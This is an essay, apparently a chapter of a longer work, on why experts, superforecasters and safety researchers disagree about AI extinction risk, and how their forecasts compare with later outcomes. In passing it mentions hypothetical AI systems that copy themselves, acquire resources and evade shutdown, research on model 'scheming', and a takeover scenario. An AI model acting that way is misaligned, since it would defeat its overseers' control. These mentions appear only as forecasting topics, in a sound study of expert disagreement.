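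### Which conditions seem to matter

Discussion among like-minded people does not always make their views more extreme. An encyclopedia entry, *Group polarization*, cites studies by Karpowitz, Grönlund and their colleagues in which organised discussion among like-minded people produced no polarisation. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization*, studied discussion more generally, randomly assigning people to groups to see how a group's make-up affected its members. They found that participants persuaded one another but did not generally move towards the extremes.

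It seems to matter more whether the group hears arguments from the other side, either from opponents in the room or in a fair briefing paper. Groups also do better when the question has a checkable answer and when members gain more from being right than from sounding loyal. A shared task may help too. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, summarises research on Wikipedia in which politically divided teams of editors wrote better articles than like-minded teams or teams of moderates. The divided teams' debates were more competitive but also longer and more constructive. The editors chose which articles to work on, though, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

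The AI dispute only partly meets these conditions. Both sides publish their arguments, so anyone can read the opposing case, but no one can yet check a forecast of extinction or of lasting safety.

### Insularity among safety researchers

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the people who research AI's extreme risks as living in a bubble, a group whose members hear mostly one another and so mistake their shared view for the general or obvious one. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation close to effective altruism that also funds much of this research. Because the article criticises its own funder's circle, it is more believable than the same complaint from a rival would be.

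Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has hired people from AI companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism. The Alignment Forum, a website where many safety researchers publish, admits people only after existing members have come to trust them, and working professionally on AI safety is not enough. These facts show that a fairly small circle funds, hires and admits its own members, but not that anyone's opinion has changed as a result.

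The remaining evidence is testimony. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. In the example of the five friends, this would mean choosing not to ask outsiders for the missing arguments. Transformer also quotes researchers who warn that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers on AI "scheming", and that the group's worries may lead it to read too much into a model's behavior. This suspicion is reasonable given who writes the papers, but it is not a measurement of bias.

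Members do criticise one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for research into what happens inside AI models "misguided". But this dispute is about how to reduce the danger, and people can argue fiercely about that while rarely hearing anyone doubt that the danger is real.

Selection makes this evidence hard to interpret. Many leading researchers say they joined the field because of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute to study the danger. If they were already worried when they joined, the group did not cause their worry, though it may have made them more certain. A training programme called MATS offers a way to separate selection from the group's influence. It is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so many applicants must narrowly miss a place. Researchers could ask all applicants to estimate the risk before admissions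 decisions are made, then ask again two years later and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If the first group had become much more worried than the second, the programme would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to find out whether participants had learned something true or had only heard one side.

### Company staff

People inside AI companies may hear a slanted selection of arguments for a different reason. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments concerned appearances rather than the quality of the work, he said, and people avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard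 than claims about its downsides.

This testimony comes from one or two people at one company. If it is accurate, employees who dissent risk wasting their work rather than losing friends. An employee who drops a project on harms may not have changed her mind, but her colleagues will hear one fewer argument for worrying. After enough such decisions, staff could honestly report that they have seen little evidence of danger. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly free of commercial pressure, so any such effect may have grown with the business.

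### Critics of AI hype

Sceptics have also had a comfortable majority. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on extreme AI risks as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A young computer scientist who privately took the danger seriously would have had good reason to keep quiet, and her silence would have made the consensus look firmer than it was. This evidence is also testimony, and the attitude it describes has since weakened, because the subject is now popular with students.

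Critics within effective altruism report the opposite pressure. In December 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* argued that the movement was ignoring clear signs that human-level AI was not close. Its author felt "crazy" for disagreeing and expected nobody to listen. The replies on the movement's own forum were mixed. One commenter agreed that effective altruists expected such AI too soon, but thought that even a 10% chance justified their work. Another objected that money spent on AI safety could do more good elsewhere. These commenters answered the argument, though a single thread can't show how members usually treat dissenters.

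Later events have also contradicted the author's examples. The author mocked a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90% of code, and described AI as having little practical or financial value. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. The author distrusted benchmarks as artificial, but AI has since solved famous open questions in mathematics, which nobody designed to make AI look good. The author also thought AI investment was very probably a bubble, but said that nobody could predict when it would burst, so that forecast is harder to check.

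The movement's neglect of these warnings is therefore poor evidence that it was in a bubble, because people who judged AI progress correctly would have neglected them too. But its members could also have heard only one side and been right by luck. The post suggests a better test, which is how people respond when a prediction fails. The author feared that believers in rapid progress would reinterpret a crash as a success. Sceptics who expected progress to stall now face the same temptation to reinterpret a failed prediction.

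## Why AI forecasters disagree after hearing each other's arguments

Researchers have twice brought forecasters together to exchange arguments about AI risk for weeks or months, and both times the two sides hardly changed their forecasts. If people disagreed about AI mainly because they had heard only one side, studying the other side's case should have brought them closer together.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI and other dangers with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that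 kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI, though both underestimated its progress in mathematics.

Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly heard the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also debating a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute designed a second project partly to test these objections.

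### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The follow-up ran in April and May 2023. For the sceptical side, the organisers invited nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. For the "concerned" side, they looked for people likely to put the risk above 10% and found 11 safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

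The sceptics and the concerned participants all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also did extra reading and questioned experts on AI risk.

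| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments seem to explain little of this change. Three of the six said they changed their minds because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument, namely a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

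Opponents who work together on other subjects also seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the participants had failed to engage with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories about AI need support from real examples. The concerned participants included all three points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported that their opponents were worried about rapid progress, the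 difficulty of controlling AI and companies' incentives to be careless.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned participants' case left out its opening point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the reverse of the sceptics' main argument. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them.

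Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But the result makes it hard to argue that the sceptics would have become alarmed if someone had explained the problem to them.

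### How to score a crux

The two groups might instead have disagreed about what AI would do in the next few years. To find out, they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers asked for forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all of these concerned events before 2030.

The organisers gave each crux two scores. One measured how far a person could expect to change her own estimate once she knew the answer, and the other measured how much closer two people could expect their estimates to get. Both took account of how likely each answer was. For example, the median sceptic would have raised his estimate about tenfold if AI had killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. But he gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so the crux scored low.

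One of the best cruxes was whether the testing nonprofit METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The organisers calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap for each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The middle pair consisted of a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned participant they called Yael.

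| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe, before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two possible gaps, the organisers needed a single probability that testers would find the abilities. They converted Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into odds of 0.176 and 0.460, multiplied these and took the square root. The result is odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

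0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

On this calculation, resolving the crux would close about 1 point of the 22.7-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and applied that percentage to the 22.7 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

The crux brings Blake and Yael closer together only if testers don't find the abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. If testers do find them, the gap grows, because Yael's estimate rises by almost 8 points and Blake's hardly changes. The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers had found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

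A forecaster can expect to change his estimate only slightly without being stubborn. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, he cannot consistently think he has more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already amounts to 0.1%. The two sides may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. A worried person who hears that an AI resisted shutdown may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. LeCun's calm account of the Hugging Face hack shows that people can interpret real events just as differently.

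Several popular talking points made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% and whether Democrats would become twice as likely as Republicans to call AI a top priority. Near-term expectations therefore seem to explain little of the dispute. But the organisers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change people's minds much more.

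### Whose change of mind would matter

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

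Rosenberg and colleagues think this pattern, which looks tribal, is more likely to come from trust than from deference to one's social circle. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something. We cannot tell from the forecasts which explanation is right.

Researchers could try to test whether a sceptic follows other superforecasters out of loyalty or because he takes their opinions as a sign of new evidence. They could show him the evidence that had persuaded the others, without telling him that it had persuaded them. If he valued their opinions only as a sign of new evidence, the evidence should move him about as much as news that they had changed their minds. If he changed his mind only after hearing that they had, loyalty would be a more plausible explanation, though he might also trust their reading of the evidence more than his own.

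### The next hundred years and the next thousand

The two groups disagreed less about how capable AI will become than about what will happen afterwards. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

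The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might also decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

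| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%. Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute is therefore about how fast events will move. Everyone knew that the main question ended in 2100, so the dispute did not come from a misunderstanding about the period.

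The organisers asked about a wider set of outcomes as well as a longer period. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, it was about five times as high, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. Only the longer period narrowed the gap both as a ratio and in percentage points.

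The agreement may also be shallow. Most evidence that people can forecast world events comes from questions that resolve within two years. Two people who have no idea what will happen in 2800 may both choose a middling number without having similar reasons.

### Whether a "worldview" explains anything

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants start from the fact that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. The sceptics also distrust long theoretical arguments about the future, which the concerned participants are more willing to trust. Both groups think extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that AI will wipe out a species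 that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, whereas the concerned group thinks it is the claim that humans will survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

A difference in worldview describes the disagreement well, but it may not explain it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a worldview is a set of priors and a habit of giving some kinds of evidence higher likelihood ratios than others. Saying that a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% because he has a worldview in which such disasters are very unlikely only restates his estimate.

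A worldview explains more if it also predicts what people think about other subjects. A reader of the institute's summary argued that we need to know whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments in general. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. On that view, the sceptics would argue the same way if they were predicting something new.

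Rosenberg and colleagues would like to test whether the difference appears in other debates and whether it is related to accuracy. Until someone does, "worldview" is mostly a label for the disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

### How recruitment shaped the result

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap of about 20 points does not show how divided informed people are in general. In the tournament, which had not selected people for disagreement, the experts and superforecasters were less than 3 points apart on extinction.

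Recruitment probably also affected how much people changed their minds. The organisers looked for participants with well-developed reasons for their views, and the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried. The 22 participants were therefore unlikely to include anyone who could be easily persuaded by the other side's arguments.

The sceptical and concerned participants also differed in profession and social circle. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned participants came through a funder of AI safety work and the effective altruism community around it. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of forecasting experience from that of social circle. A better test would include worried superforecasters and unworried safety researchers. If worried and unworried superforecasters disagreed as much as the original two groups did, forecasting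 experience could not be the main cause of the disagreement.

### Which premises people disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract conclusions and their premises from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the basic points on which their arguments conflicted. The table shows the results for existential risk. The last column shows the results expected if conflicts were spread in proportion to the kinds of premises people used.

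| Type of premise | Share of basic conflicts | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be beyond repair. In the debate about AI companions, however, people also disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship and how much it matters, although the sample was too small to show that such conflicts were more common than expected.

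Different values therefore seem to be a minor cause of the dispute over existential risk, at least among podcast guests. However, speakers often leave their values unstated, and the language models that supplied missing premises may not have inferred those values correctly. Koçak and colleagues also point out that Rosenberg's forecasters disagreed mainly about causes and predictions. This is weaker support than it seems, because the forecasters' main task was to estimate a probability, which leaves little room for a dispute about values.

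These results also don't count against motivated reasoning. Kunda's theory allows for more bias in forecasts than in beliefs about plain facts, so biased people would also disagree mostly about causes and the future. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why their speakers argue as they do.

### What people know about the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found more support for the idea that the two sides have different information. It surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, and their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. The least worried people were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend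 to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

These experts may be calm because they know little about the danger, but people who find it implausible also have little reason to read about it. Someone unfamiliar with the technical term may still have considered whether an AI would resist shutdown. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and about one in eleven participants was a safety researcher. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

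The forecasting project suggests that ignorance does not fully explain the disagreement. Its sceptics studied the case for concern for weeks, could repeat most of it and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. But they were mostly superforecasters, and the AI researchers in Field's survey might respond differently.

People who are new to the subject seem to change their views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put objections to him. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event were matched, the median estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

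Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so lower starting points don't explain why the newcomers raised theirs more often. People reasoning honestly would also have moved less if they already knew the arguments.

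But newcomers may be easier to persuade of anything. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. If a sceptic had given the talk, the same newcomers might have moved the other way. A follow-up survey could randomly assign people to hear either a worried speaker or a sceptical one first, then the other. If the newcomers reached the same views regardless of the order, they would be responding to the arguments and not just to the latest speaker.

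### Why the role of motives remains open

Rosenberg and colleagues do not rule out motivated reasoning. They ask how much argument shapes belief, given that thoughtful people engaged for weeks and barely converged, and they cite Kunda's work among the possible answers. But their project could not confirm that motives were responsible, because people with different priors would also keep disagreeing if they exchanged arguments and learned few new facts. The organisers did not randomly assign people to sides, as Little and Nunnari did in their study of arguing, or show them matched pieces of evidence with opposite conclusions.

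One commenter on the institute's summary argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising his estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a reason to look for bias among safety researchers, but it doesn't show that they are biased. A superforecaster may also take pride in staying calm when other people make dramatic predictions.

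Some participants changed their minds even though doing so did not flatter them. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because people were taking the danger more seriously than expected. Someone who mainly wanted to defend an alarming forecast could have ignored that news. Yet when the organisers had asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected them to make little difference. People may therefore be poor judges of what will change their minds, which would also make the crux scores less reliable.

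The 2023 forecasts could still be used to test for motivated reasoning, because participants stated in advance how they would respond to particular events. If METR finds by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, researchers can check whether the sceptics raise their estimates as far as they said they would. If it doesn't, they can check whether the concerned participants lower theirs. People may have good reasons to depart from their earlier answers, since much else will have happened by then. But if people on one side kept finding such reasons only when the result was unwelcome, that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than their failure to agree in 2023.

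## Checking forecasts against outcomes and forecasters' interests

We can now check some forecasts from the 2022 tournament against what happened and see who was wrong and in which direction. Forecasters with opposite wishes should err in opposite directions if they predict what they would like to happen, but mostly in the same direction if they all lack the same knowledge.

### How the test works

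Suppose enthusiasts predict that AI will score 55% on a hard exam next year and sceptics predict 35%. The table shows each camp's error (its forecast minus the actual score) for three possible results.

| Actual score | Enthusiasts' error | Sceptics' error | Average error | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −20 | −40 | −30 | Mostly shared error |
| 55% | 0 | −20 | −10 | Only the sceptics are wrong |
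| 45% | +10 | −10 | 0 | Opposite errors |

The camps are 20 points apart in every row, so the size of their disagreement couldn't show which pattern would appear. If the score is 75%, both camps' forecasts were far too low, and a wish held by only one camp cannot be the main cause. If it is 45%, each camp erred in the direction it might have liked. Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could honest people with different priors.

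A better test is to ask the same people to forecast both things they want more of and things they want less of. An employee with shares in an AI company presumably wants AI systems to score well on exams and cause few accidents. If he merely overestimates how fast AI is advancing and spreading, his forecasts for both scores and accidents will probably be too high. If his forecasts are too high for scores but too low for accidents, his errors match what he wants to happen.

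Neither version of this check can detect a wish that everyone shares. For example, enthusiasts and sceptics might both forecast too little change because they want their own working lives to change slowly.

### The tournament's first results

In September 2025 the tournament's organisers published scores for the 38 of its 172 questions that had known outcomes. The questions covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, clean energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to the AI results that occurred.

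| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Because the same advances in language models produced all four results, they can be counted as a single surprise, which by a rough calculation with Bayes' rule favors the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the results to be independent.

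Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. People who specialize in a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and this will look like insight or bias depending on how the technology turns out.

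Across all the scored questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who has learned from experience that little usually changes will do well on most subjects but badly on a fast-moving one. That could explain the superforecasters' low numbers for AI even if they had no wish to stay calm.

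Forecasters had also made this mistake before. *AI forecasting two years in*, a LessWrong post about events up to June 2023, describes an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. AI scored at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible. The post's author and other experts the author talked to had also underestimated progress.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Several of the panel's forecasts were outdated within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that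 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of the 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, which makes the jump less dramatic. Even so, AI reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measurement by METR, the testing nonprofit. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of work by a human expert. METR's estimate for the best model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's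 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

How people respond to failed predictions is better evidence of bias than the failures themselves, and the panel has begun to adjust its views. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.39 of a level among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Superforecasters started below the experts but have nearly caught up. Protecting a reputation for scepticism would have given them a reason not to raise their ratings.

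### Todd's comparison of the groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of forecasts with events. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead generally took six to 18 months.

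Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (roughly, current sales projected over a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

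Research mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

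Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, and people accused him of falling for company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he lists his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast for the end of 2026 that may prove too high, and most of them have ordinary explanations. He did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he corrected these errors, as one would expect if he had lacked information rather than wanted a particular answer.

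Company leaders do much worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades predictions. Four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 were misses, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd looks instead at how late the predictions were. According to both, company leaders tend to err in the direction that helps them raise money.

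### What the common error says about bias

Superforecasters, academics, the general public and Todd share few financial interests, yet their forecasts were all too low, so most of the error probably came from shared ignorance. Motivated reasoning could still explain some of the differences between the groups. Company leaders were the only group whose errors clearly matched an interest, but their errors were the smallest, perhaps because they had seen models that nobody else had seen.

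All these forecasts concern one technology over a short period, so they amount to little more than a single observation. If progress had stalled in 2025, company leaders would have come last in Todd's ranking and superforecasters might have come first, even though everyone's reasoning would have been the same.

Forecasts by people worried about AI can also be checked. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

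| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
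| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

These forecasters overestimated what AI could do on only one of the five tests, which is not what we would expect if they had wanted their fears confirmed. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They most clearly overestimated public concern. This could be wishful thinking, since people who think a danger is urgent may well hope that others will notice it, but many forecasters seem to have just picked a round number.

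Other worried forecasters did overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It put the figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

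### Why being right about abilities does not settle the danger

A forecaster can predict every AI test score correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone, because the danger also depends on whether people can control the systems and how governments respond. Test scores provide little evidence about either. In the 2023 forecasting project, the two sides largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century but disagreed about the consequences.

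In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the long-term risks. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because only 38 questions had outcomes and participants differed little in accuracy. But neither camp can cite the results as proof that better forecasters share its view.

Capabilities do matter to the risk, however. In mid-2026 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only slow and rapid progress. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is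 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If recent results persuade her to raise that chance to 80%, her estimate becomes 8.4%.

Sceptics who thought AI was safe because it would advance slowly therefore have to reconsider, but the test scores give no such reason to those who thought it was safe because people would keep control of it. Superforecasters also think some kinds of harm are likely. They put the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

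### What each camp stands to gain

People in every camp have interests that could influence what they predict, and money is only one of them.

| Group | What its members may gain | Forecast of AI's abilities that suits them | Forecast of catastrophe that suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and leaders of AI companies | Pay, shares, investment, pride in the work | High | Low, although a little danger makes the product sound powerful |
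| Safety organisations | Grants, jobs, a sense of purpose | High | High, although they would also like to survive |
| Critics of AI hype | Readers, speaking invitations, a name for seeing through nonsense | Low | Low |
| Superforecasters and senior academics | A reputation for sound judgement | Moderate | Low |

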